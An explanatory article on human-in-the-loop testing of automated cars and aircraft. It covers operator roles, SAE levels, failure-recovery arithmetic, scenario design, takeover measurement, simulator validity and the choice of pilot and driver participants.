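# Human-in-the-loop testing of autonomous systems: methods, operator performance and effects on validation

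## What is human-in-the-loop testing, and why is it needed?

Human-in-the-loop testing evaluates an automated system together with a person who operates it, supervises it or backs it up, and who can change what happens. That person may be a driver in a car that steers itself on the motorway, a pilot with the autopilot engaged, or a control-room employee who helps driverless vehicles when they have problems. Many automated vehicles and aircraft are safe only if such a person notices a failure and responds correctly, and human-in-the-loop testing checks whether this happens. It is one part of validation, the gathering of evidence that a system, with its users, is safe and fit for its real use.

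Human-in-the-loop testing comes from aviation. *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluations* (Silva-Martinez, Vos and colleagues, 2022), an account of how NASA runs such tests, dates systematic work to around the Second World War, when test pilots evaluated displays, controls, seats and cockpit layouts. NASA's definition requires participants who represent the eventual users, and hardware, software and procedures that represent the real ones. NASA runs some tests early, in mock-ups of wood and foam board, while changes are still cheap. It runs others late, on equipment as close as possible to the flight model, to confirm that a crew can do what the mission requires.

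Researchers who study drivers often use a simulator. The one in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) contains a real Peugeot 308 without its powertrain. Three projectors show a 180-degree view on a curved screen in front of the car, and three monitors show the mirror views. The simulated car can drive itself and hand control back to the driver, so researchers can observe a person switching between automated and manual driving without putting anyone on a road.

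In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the driving program in a virtual world, without a human participant, and check how it controls or predicts the movement of simulated vehicles. A traffic simulator can build the road, add vehicles and change the weather, but, as *TransCAVE-E* (2026) notes, these functions do not give a participant a sequence of tasks or record how the participant behaves. Adding a person can still be a small technical change. In the simulator that *InterSim* (2026) describes, a person using a steering wheel and pedals controls the simulated car through the same interface as a driving algorithm, with the same throttle, brake and steering commands. Researchers can run the same scenario with and without the person and compare the results.

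Engineers can also simulate the person with a driver model, a set of equations or a trained program that stands in for a human driver. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists several models for following another car or changing lanes, and notes that uncertain and nonlinear human behaviour limits their accuracy even when they derive from large datasets of real driving. A more basic problem for safety claims is that the modeller chooses how long the simulated driver takes to take over and how often the takeover succeeds. If those values are wrong, running more simulated trips will not correct the error.

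The meaning of "human in the loop" varies. In *CommonRoad-Game*, Bi and Wang (2026) use it for tests in which people drive the other cars, so that an automated car's motion planner has to deal with live traffic instead of a recording. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) restricts the term to systems in which a person must approve or reject every recommendation, and uses "human on the loop" for a person who monitors the system and steps in when necessary. The broad sense given at the start covers both of the department's categories, but not Bi and Wang's human drivers, who have no part in running the automated car.

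### The roles a person can have

An operator is anyone who controls, supervises or backs up the system. In the simplest role, a manual controller does all the driving or flying, which gives testers a baseline for comparison. A continuous supervisor lets the automation steer and control speed but watches it the whole time and corrects it. For example, a driver might see that cruise control is closing on the car ahead in a bend, and brake. A fallback operator may attend to something else until the system requests a takeover.

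Operators need not be in the vehicle. The engineering association SAE International distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants in its standard vocabulary for automated cars, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A remote driver steers and brakes in real time from somewhere else, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car that it can drive over the bag.

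A safety driver supervises a test vehicle and intervenes to prevent a crash. Safety drivers act as any other supervisor would, but their purpose is to protect a test of the automation, and the test does not usually measure their performance.

One person can hold several of these roles in a single trip. The owner of a car with a traffic-jam feature drives to the motorway, becomes the fallback when the feature takes over in slow traffic, and becomes the driver again when the jam clears.

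### What the driver must do at level 2 and level 3

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels by how the person and the system divide the work, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road a person could drive). Most human-in-the-loop testing of cars concerns levels 2 and 3.

At level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest. (SAE calls this level "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance" for level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed.) A level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver must watch for all of them, judge whether the system is handling the situation, and take over immediately when it is not, even if the system gives no warning.

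At level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set limits, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The driver may look away and need not supervise the car, but SAE requires them to stay receptive, much as a person can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. When the system detects a fault in itself or is about to leave its limits, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") early enough for the driver to respond, and it may keep driving for several seconds after the request. The driver must also react to obvious mechanical failures that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre, which SAE expects the driver to notice from the pull of the car. SAE does not expect the driver to notice less obvious failures, such as missing glass in a wing mirror.

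From level 4 up, the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself, and the person inside is a passenger. Some level 3 cars can also stop in their lane if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. SAE treats this as a way to limit damage, and the driver is still responsible for taking over.

These duties are expectations. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer sets the level according to what the design intends, so a driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still, by definition, its fallback. A regulator can therefore learn from the level what the driver is supposed to do, but how often drivers do it has to be measured.

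### Why the person belongs inside the system under test

Harm occurs when the automation fails and the operator does not correct the failure, so testing the automation alone shows how often it fails but not how often people get hurt. Having an operator present may not prevent harm. In missile defence, for example, the Department of Defense notes that the time for a response can be so short that an operator cannot respond effectively, trusts the system blindly, or refuses to trust it. Assumptions about how people would respond have also proved wrong in civil aviation, including in the two 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

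A system's safety can depend heavily on its operator. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours a car gets into a situation from which only its driver can rescue it. If drivers fail on 1% of those occasions, there is one unrecovered failure per million hours. If they fail on 20%, there is one per 50,000 hours, a rate twenty times as high with the same car.

The rate of unrecovered failures is U = λ × p, where λ is the rate at which the driver has to step in and p is the share of those occasions on which the driver fails to recover. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same product for test cars and their human supervisors. It seems that separate teams could measure λ and p and then multiply the results. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a deliberately simplified example in which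 a task goes wrong 5% of the time and the recovery also goes wrong 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 0.25%.

That multiplication is correct only if p describes recovery from those very failures, under the conditions in which they occur. A figure for p from some other setting will not do, because p changes when λ changes. Suppose that engineers improve the car in the example tenfold:

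| Driver must step in | Driver fails to recover | Unrecovered failures |
|---|---|---|
| once per 10,000 hours | 1% | one per 1,000,000 hours |
| once per 10,000 hours | 20% | one per 50,000 hours |
| once per 100,000 hours | 1% | one per 10,000,000 hours |
| once per 100,000 hours | 20% | one per 500,000 hours |

An analyst who assumes p stays at 1% will report one unrecovered failure per ten million hours. But if drivers stop paying attention because failures are so rare, and p climbs to 20%, the true rate is one per 500,000 hours. The improved car is then half as safe as the old one was with attentive drivers. In general, a tenfold cut in λ lowers U only if p rises by less than a factor of ten. Koopman and Osyk expect p to rise as failures become rarer. They argue that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so supervision becomes harder as the automation matures.

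A pair of checkers fails only when both miss the same hazard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that the benefit of a pair therefore depends on how weakly their errors are correlated, as well as on how often each one fails. In its example, a human researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant misses everything that the researcher misses, the figure is 20%, the same as for the researcher alone. On the road, fog or low sun can prevent a camera and a driver from seeing a hazard at the same moment, so a value of p from clear-weather tests would be too low for the conditions that matter most.

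Waiting for failures to occur naturally is impractical. If a system fails once every 10,000 hours, someone who drives it for an hour a day would encounter a failure about every 27 years. Testers therefore cause faults deliberately (failure injection). This creates another problem, because a participant who encounters a failure in the first hour has not had the years of uneventful driving that an owner may have had.

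### Bainbridge's argument

The reason to expect p to rise as λ falls comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

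Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may make the same mistakes and be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from clumsy control. Operators also take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

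Operators can also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Faking extra failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system.

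She recommended that operators regularly control the system by hand or, failing that, practice on a simulator, and that responses to any failure that unfolds within seconds be automatic. However, simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

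Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies and reported no new experiment. The argument applies only partly to cars. Most owners of a level 2 or level 3 car still drive part of each trip by hand, which should slow the loss of manual skill. But they have seconds to take over, where a plant operator may have minutes, and car makers do not send them to a simulator every few months. More recently, *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that as automation becomes more robust, people grow less aware of their situation and less likely to take over when they should. The size of this effect in drivers and pilots has to be measured.

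### Testing the operator and protecting the test

In a test of the operator, researchers arrange a failure and measure the person's response, counting a late or wrong response as information about p. The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, including the inattentive ones.

Engineers road-test new automation to learn about λ, with a safety driver there to prevent injuries. Because a late response can cause a crash, the company has every reason to choose careful people, train them and keep their shifts short. The better it does this, the less its safety drivers resemble ordinary customers.

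Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Thousands of hours of road testing without a crash are evidence about the automation together with a trained safety driver. A level 4 car in service won't have that driver to intervene. (SAE still classes the car as level 4 during the test, since the level depends on the intended product.) A level 2 car will still have a driver, but one who is untrained and may be inattentive. In both cases, applying the crash-free record to the car in service requires further evidence about what happened at each intervention and what would have happened without it.

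The arithmetic above also applies to the safety driver, and how well people do this job is itself an empirical question. Koopman and Osyk say a company that tests on public roads should show that its supervisors are alert and able to respond in time, that they handle failures adequately when they respond, and that the automation fails in a pattern a person can supervise.

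## How is a test with human operators set up and measured?

Safety arguments for automated vehicles often contain a claim such as "the driver will take over if the system fails". Testers cannot check this claim until they make it more exact. They might write that at least 95% of drivers who are reading on a phone when the car requests a takeover will steer around a stationary obstacle within eight seconds and hit nothing else. An experiment could show this version to be false, because it specifies the operator's state, the event, the correct response, the time allowed and the highest acceptable value of p, the share of occasions on which the driver fails.

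In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense recommends that testers derive testable hypotheses from a system's requirements and from the situations in which people will use it, but warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too vague or inconsistent to test. Whoever writes a hypothesis should also set the pass mark before anyone collects data, because a team that sets it afterwards can choose whichever measure or cut-off the system satisfies.

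Silva-Martinez and colleagues explain that NASA distinguishes tests from informal evaluations. In an evaluation, one or a few people try part of a task and discuss it, which produces mostly comments. A test follows a script through a realistic scenario, with a minimum number of participants (typically five or ten), and records response times, errors and workload as well as comments. NASA accepts only a test for verification, the formal confirmation that a design meets its requirements. A test with five or ten people will usually reveal a switch that is out of reach, but that is far too few people to show that 95% of operators respond correctly.

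NASA's process has three phases. In the strategic phase, the developer sets out the equipment, objectives, measures and schedule for the whole project, then writes a detailed plan for each test. In the tactical phase, specialists check whether the plan would address the requirements, medical staff look for health risks, and the draft procedures for any complex or hazardous test get a safety review. An ethics board must also approve research on human subjects unless an official rules the test exempt. The operational phase begins with a test readiness review, mainly to protect participants and staff. The test conductor then runs the test, checks with the participants that the data and comments are accurate, and reports the results to the people responsible for the design.

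### Choosing the scenario

An automated system can encounter far more situations than testers could run with a human operator. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that engineers first run the software through fast simulations without human operators, possibly trillions of scenarios, to find where it succeeds, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They then run it on the computer it will use in service, and connect that computer to simulators with human operators. Closed-track trials and realistic exercises come last. The slow, expensive tests should cover conditions where the outcome is in doubt, because a test with a predictable result adds little evidence. If a realistic test contradicts the earlier simulations, engineers should look for the wrong assumption in the simulations and correct it.

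This sequence suits software better than people. Fast simulations can show when a car will need its driver but not which of those situations drivers find hard, so somebody has to study the handover itself. The department cites a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team used system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding where a command would create a hazard if given at the wrong time, for too long or not at all. The aircraft had already passed its mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. In some cases the procedures for handing control between the person and the automation were ambiguous.

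*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready-made set of scenarios for level 3 cars, developed for the German car industry's research association. The simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver works on a distracting task. Then the car requests a takeover, and four striped safety beacons appear across the lane 221 metres ahead, eight seconds away. In some scenarios a single lane change is enough. In others the next lane is closed too, or a faster car is coming up from behind and the driver has to brake and let it pass before moving over. The researchers used preliminary studies to set that car's distance and speed so that a driver who swerved as soon as the alarm sounded would fail.

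The beacons and the car behind appear only at the moment of the request, so no participant can spot the problem early by glancing up. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since real obstacles are often visible before an alarm, and drivers who look up now and then would benefit. Schömig and colleagues intend the test for comparing displays and warnings during development, where it matters most that everyone faces the same situation, and not for a car's final approval.

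### Choosing the setting

The more dangerous the failure, the less real the setting can be. The table compares the usual choices.

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mock-up: a full-size model with few working parts | Whether people can reach, see and read the controls | How they respond to a failure as it develops |
| Part-task simulator: one display or one piece of the job | Whether people understand a warning and can act on it | Whether they would notice it among their other work |
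| Full-mission simulator: the whole job from start to finish | Responses to dangerous failures, with the same events for everyone | Behaviour under real risk |
| "Wizard of Oz" vehicle: a hidden person poses as the automation | Behaviour with automation that does not exist yet | Responses to the automation's own mistakes |
| Test track | Responses with real motion and real braking | Behaviour in ordinary traffic |
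| Public road | Behaviour in ordinary traffic, with real risk | Responses to failures too dangerous to cause |

Even a simple mock-up can give misleading results, so before a formal test NASA measures how far the mock-up departs from the official design and compares the differences with limits agreed in advance. Silva-Martinez and colleagues give the example of a display with a higher resolution than the real one. Participants might read its text easily, but the result would be invalid because the crew will have the lower-resolution screen. NASA also does not accept virtual reality on its own for verification, because people misjudge distances in it and operating a virtual switch by hand can feel unnatural.

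A full-mission simulator has to reproduce routine tasks as well as emergencies. Werfelman (2014), in *In the Loop*, summarises a study of pilots flying a very light jet alone, in which researchers from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted both the preparation and the flight to be realistic. Such a simulator can record thousands of variables many times a second, and planning and analysing the study can take far longer than running it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* used a simulator on a moving platform and cites advice to reproduce only about 50% to 60% of the real motion, because people may underestimate speed in a virtual environment.

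In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden driver simulates the automation, so researchers can study participants in real traffic without building the automated system. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, used this method to study how drivers resume control when nothing is urgent. However, the hidden driver makes mistakes and does not drive exactly the same way for each participant. On a test track, a machine can drive more consistently. In *The real T(h)OR* (2019), a driving robot took the place of the automation while participants faced an emergency takeover.

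On public roads, safety precautions can alter what researchers are trying to measure. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) put 12 people in a Tesla Model S on British motorways. Autopilot drove, and an experimenter in the back seat triggered the takeover requests. For insurance reasons, all 12 had to take extended driver training first. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat, ready to prompt them or press an emergency stop button. These precautions were sensible, but ordinary owners drive without the extra training or a safety driver.

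Testers can avoid part of this trade-off by mixing real and simulated elements. The Department of Defense calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. For example, a real vehicle with a real operator might respond to simulated threats, which keeps the motion and controls real without the danger of real threats.

### Briefing participants and causing the failure

Participants need enough practice with the controls that testers don't mistake clumsiness for slowness in noticing the failure. The practice should resemble what real users get, but it can easily reveal too much about the test. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, participants drove three practice laps of 50 seconds. In two of them the car started under automation, and the researchers told participants to supervise it and press a paddle to take over when they were ready. The trials that followed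 had only 15 seconds of driving each. An experiment like this can measure how people steer once they decide to act, but it gives little evidence about whether a driver who has stopped paying attention would notice a silent failure at all.

The instructions given to participants can also affect response times. Eriksson and colleagues told drivers to obey a takeover request only when they felt it was safe, partly to remove the pressure to respond immediately. Drivers told to react as fast as possible would probably have produced shorter times in the same car. The safest wording is the one that the owner's manual or operator training will use, with no hint that a failure is coming. Participants must still know the risks and that they may stop at any time, and the ethics board must accept that participants will learn about the planned failure only afterwards.

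The failure should occur at the same point for every participant and trigger its usual alarms and side effects. Schömig and colleagues suggest having the simulator switch on the automation, so that no participant struggles with the controls and all spend the same time being driven. The Department of Defense adds that testers should find out what the system does when it expects a person to intervene and nobody does.

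### Why the first failure matters most

Before the first failure, participants have only seen the automation work, much like an owner after months of normal driving. Their response to that failure therefore indicates how such an owner would react. Once they have experienced it, they know what the experiment is about and are likely to look up more often, keep their hands nearer the wheel and remember which control to use. Their response to a second failure is less representative because, unlike most owners, they now expect to take over.

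Many experiments repeat the event anyway. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant took over nine times, always 30 to 60 seconds after a session began. *Ozone* (2026) tested ten drivers in ten takeover scenarios, with and without a display that pointed out missed hazards, and averaged the results across scenarios and drivers. Eriksson and colleagues issued a request every 30 to 45 seconds, partly to reduce the effect of novelty, which gave about a dozen takeovers to manual control in 20 minutes.

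To estimate p, testers need to keep the failure novel. Suppose that ten drivers each face ten failures, four of them crash at the first one, and nobody crashes again. The success rate is 96% over all 100 attempts but 60% at the first failure. The 60% is the relevant figure if owners meet such a failure once in several years.

Repeated trials let the same person try two displays, so differences between people don't obscure the difference between the displays. They also cost much less, because observing 100 first failures requires 100 participants. Practised drivers may be good enough for choosing between two warnings, but if they are all already waiting for the alarm, a poor warning may work as well as a good one.

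Testers can limit how much drivers learn during the test. In 4 of the 12 scenarios that Schömig and colleagues use, the car requests a takeover but the driver does not have to change lanes, which discourages a fixed reaction. They also suggest varying the time between requests. When the first contact matters most, they recommend fewer scenarios, and to test a worst case, they would start with one in which a car approaches from behind. Although these measures hide which response the driver will need, the driver can still expect a request, since the standard course includes one about every minute for 15 minutes.

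A better way to estimate p is to use a long, uneventful drive with a single failure near the end. If testers then add more failures, they should report the first one separately. To compare two designs on first failures, they need a different group of people for each design.

### Measuring the response

Researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some stop timing when a hand touches the wheel, others at the first steering or braking, and others when the automation switches off. In the simulator, Eriksson and colleagues timed drivers until they had completed the requested action. On the road, they used video to note when the Tesla's display changed mode. Takeover times from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the definitions match.

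A fast response can still be a bad one, as when a driver swerves without checking the mirror. In *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) gave 22 participants either a text to read on a handheld device or an audio task. The type of task hardly changed how quickly people reacted, but those with the handheld device controlled the car significantly worse after taking over and got into more safety-critical situations. Reaction times alone would not have shown this difference, and Wintersberger and colleagues suggest that future studies look at drivers' awareness of the situation and their control after the takeover.

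Researchers judge the quality of a response by counting collisions and near misses and by measuring how smoothly the car moves. *Ozone* uses the standard deviations of the car's heading and speed, along with the share of successful takeovers. The takeover share is needed because a driver who does nothing and runs straight into the obstacle at constant speed has a standard deviation of zero on both measures until the impact.

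*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* ended the experiment when a participant collided with something and deleted the corresponding data, so the remaining data describe only drivers who avoided the obstacle. That may be acceptable for modelling how people steer around things, but it discards the failures, which are needed to estimate p.

Measuring takeover quality also requires a baseline, since a takeover may go badly because the road is difficult. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 participants encounter the same road-work zone four times on a test track: twice while driving manually, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. Comparing the runs after automation with the manual ones helps separate the effect of automation from the difficulty of the road works, although participants knew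 the zone well by the fourth pass.

Eye trackers record where a participant looks and for how long, so researchers can tell whether a driver checked the mirror before changing lanes. Gaze data alone cannot establish what the driver took in, because people sometimes look directly at a hazard without noticing it.

Testers also measure situation awareness, which gaze data don't fully capture. The Department of Defense divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The best-known way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s for aircraft cockpits. The simulation freezes at a moment the participant cannot predict, and the screens go blank. The participant then answers questions, such as where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is climbing and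 whether the two paths will cross. Testers compare the answers with the simulator's record of the actual situation, so they can detect when a participant is confident but wrong.

SAGAT's main drawback is the interruption. Testers cannot freeze a real motorway, and in a simulator the pause disrupts the task they want to observe. Participants who have been through one freeze may start memorising what they expect to be asked next. The answers also depend on memory, but a driver who knows where to look can handle a situation well without being able to recall every car.

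Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants complete after the task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The overall score is Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) / 15, where rᵢ is the rating of an item and wᵢ is the number of times the participant chose it. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings.

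A single rating after a 20-minute drive can miss ten seconds of overload, and people's memories of a task change. The researchers who studied light-jet pilots therefore also asked for ratings during the flight. According to Werfelman, they knew this might add to the workload they were measuring and make the flight feel less real, but they preferred it to relying only on pilots' memories.

Finally, testers compare the responses with the pass mark, and an average is the wrong number for this. Eriksson and colleagues' participants took a median of 4.56 seconds to resume control in the simulator, but the slowest takeover took 25.75 seconds. Nothing urgent was happening, so a slow response was not a failure, but a designer who saw only the median might think eight seconds was plenty. Eriksson and colleagues recommend designing for everyone up to the 95th percentile. If the claim is about the share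 of drivers who respond correctly in time, testers have to report that share.

### Do simulator results hold on the road?

Most research on handing control back to drivers comes from simulators, so its usefulness depends on how closely drivers' behavior in a simulator matches their behavior in a real car. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if the values differ but the conditions come out in the same order, for example if drivers respond faster to warning A than to warning B in both places. Relative validity is enough for choosing between the warnings, but not for calculating a rate of unrecovered failures, because the formula U = λ × p uses the actual value of p.

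Eriksson and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of takeovers on the road and in a simulator. The 12 drivers did the task on a motorway, and 26 people did the same task in the simulator, which was built around a Jaguar.

| | Simulator (26 people) | Motorway (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
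| Slowest return to manual control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The simulator did not have absolute validity, because drivers took about 1.5 seconds longer to resume control in it than on the road. At 70 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in that time. Part of the difference may not be due to simulation, since the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla group also had more experience with driver assistance. Eriksson and colleagues think these factors explain only a minor part of the gap, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found similar gaps between simulator and road.

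They also conclude that the evidence for relative validity is strong, because the times in the two settings correlated at r = 0.97 after they sorted each set from shortest to longest. Sorting paired the fastest simulator time with the fastest road time, the second fastest with the second fastest, and so on. Two lists of response times sorted this way will nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation shows that the distributions have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that a change which slows drivers in the simulator would also slow them on the road. In the simulator, the median time to resume control was longer than the median time to give it up, but on the motorway it was slightly shorter. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they hardly support the claim of relative validity.

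Other evidence also suggests that people respond faster in more realistic settings. Wintersberger and colleagues found significantly shorter reaction times on their test track than simulator studies had reported. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), a statistical model linked high-fidelity simulators to shorter takeover times than low- or medium-fidelity ones. In the same model, greater urgency was associated with faster takeovers in the simpler simulators but slower ones in the high-fidelity simulators. The researchers doubted this result and suspected that other factors were involved. If it were true, the choice of simulator would affect even which test conditions produced faster takeovers.

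The people on the track and the motorway knew that they were in an experiment, and those on the motorway had a safety driver beside them. Their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is alone and has stopped paying attention would respond, so the comparison does not establish that simulator times are pessimistic and therefore safe to use.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons of driving in simulators and on real roads. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and produced non-valid results in a third. More realistic equipment was not reliably better. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), the review found only non-valid results for gaze, however sophisticated the simulator. That survey also describes one comparison in which gaze in a high-fidelity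 simulator matched gaze on the road when demand was medium to high. Gaze during a long, quiet stretch of automated driving, when demand is low, is therefore among the least trustworthy simulator measurements.

Simulators can agree with each other and still be poor predictors of how a person drives on the road. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and also drove two different simulators. The two simulators gave largely the same results, but a driver's performance in them had little relationship to the errors the assessor recorded on the road. A simulator may still predict how a group will do on average, but this study gives little reason to use one to decide which individuals are fit to supervise an automated car.

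Researchers therefore have to establish validity for each measure and each task. To check a value of p from a simulator, a team could run a harmless version of the takeover on a real road, with the same controls and instructions and similar people, and compare the results. It could not safely run the dangerous version, so for the failures that matter most, the team must partly assume that simulator results hold on the road.

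## Who should take part, and how many people are enough?

A measured value of p, the share of occasions on which the operator fails to recover, applies to the people who took part in the test and others like them. Manufacturers already employ test pilots and engineers who are easy to schedule and know the procedures. If those people respond better than customers will, a test that relies on them will underestimate p.

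*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an A320 simulator of the highest grade. All 16 had been A320 captains. Each flew with an instructor in the other seat and faced three emergencies: wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) just after take-off, a jammed stabiliser on approach, and an unreliable speed display caused by a blockage of the tubes that measure airspeed.

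| Emergency | Alarm | Test pilots (mean) | Airline pilots (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear | Yes | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed stabiliser | Yes | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Unreliable airspeed | No | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

In the two emergencies with an alarm, the differences in reaction time were small enough to be due to chance. With unreliable airspeed, the pilots had to notice for themselves that the displayed speed did not fit the aircraft's behaviour. The timing ran from the blockage until the pilot levelled the aircraft, so it includes diagnosis and the manoeuvre as well as the first reaction.

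Sixteen pilots are enough to show that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation was about seven seconds in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 12 to 26 seconds. The study can't establish the cause. The test pilots averaged about 10,700 flight hours and the airline pilots about 7,300, so general experience may explain part of the difference. All the participants were Chinese men, and all the airline pilots worked for one airline. They also knew that something would go wrong, so both groups were probably faster than they would be on an ordinary flight.

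Testing eight airline pilots also reveals little about how long the slowest pilots would take to respond. If response times follow a bell curve, an estimated 5% of airline pilots would take longer than about 54 seconds. With so few pilots tested, the true cutoff for the slowest 5% could plausibly be as high as 65 seconds.

Still, a gap of this size could reverse the result of a test. If an aircraft needed a response within 30 seconds, about 85% of test pilots but only about 3% of airline pilots would respond in time, on the same bell-curve assumption. Using expert participants seems to distort results less when a clear alarm starts the response. Even then, the airline pilots flew less accurately. In the wind shear, they were 3.6 degrees away from the target pitch on average, compared with 2.3 degrees for the test pilots.

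### Choosing pilots and drivers

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, give a reason to expect such differences. They work at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, and wrote for the FAA division that decides what training a new aircraft requires. They explain that experts process information differently from novices and use different strategies to diagnose and solve problems. A test pilot may therefore solve a problem differently from a line pilot (one who flies an airline's regular services), and testers cannot correct for this by adding a few seconds to the test pilot's time. Cardosi and colleagues also found no model or source of data that reliably predicts what pilots will do in service.

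When the FAA division tests pilots on new equipment, it usually uses two or three crews in addition to the agency's own pilots. US law now requires such assessments to include airline pilots with varying experience and pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the inclusion of airline pilots, but several warned that foreign crews would make the results harder to interpret.

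If a foreign crew fails, the cause may be the new display, training that the FAA does not control, or the airline's own procedures. Cardosi and colleagues cite a study in which crews with English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with the technical words in the handbook. In some cultures, pilots are also less willing to point out a fault or admit that a task was hard. Two or three crews are too few to separate these explanations, and a wide mix of experience makes it harder.

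This is a good argument for testing more crews, but a weaker one for leaving foreign crews out. If an airline abroad will fly the aircraft, its users include pilots who read English checklists slowly, and a test without them gives less varied results that don't represent those users. Cardosi and colleagues accept that participants should cover the intended users' range of experience, but object to going beyond it. Variety does make testing more expensive. If the standard deviation of response times doubles, testers need four times as many crews to estimate the average equally precisely.

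The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published more detailed advice in December 2025, after reviewing the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (GAMA Publication 23) is voluntary and recommends three to five crews for tests that count towards an aircraft's certification. That number includes any crews from the certification authority, and it should be more than three if the design is especially new or complex.

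Some of the pilots should have close to the minimum hours for flying the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. GAMA wants a mix of captains and first officers and, where practical, two or three language or cultural backgrounds. Both members of a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences in procedures don't interfere with the test. Height matters only in tests of reach or clearance, which should include people near the limits of 5 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in.

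For certification tests, GAMA prefers airline pilots most and development test pilots least. It reverses this order for evaluations early in development, partly because test pilots may be the only people qualified to fly an immature aircraft. Test pilots who helped develop the design, the scenario or the test plan should not take part, because they know what will happen and how the designers expect a crew to respond.

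GAMA wants crews trained well enough to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a mistake, but without so much emphasis on one failure alert that they expect that failure. Recent, thorough training makes it easier to attribute an error to the design. It also leaves the crews better prepared than an airline pilot whose last simulator session was months ago, so these tests would probably underestimate p.

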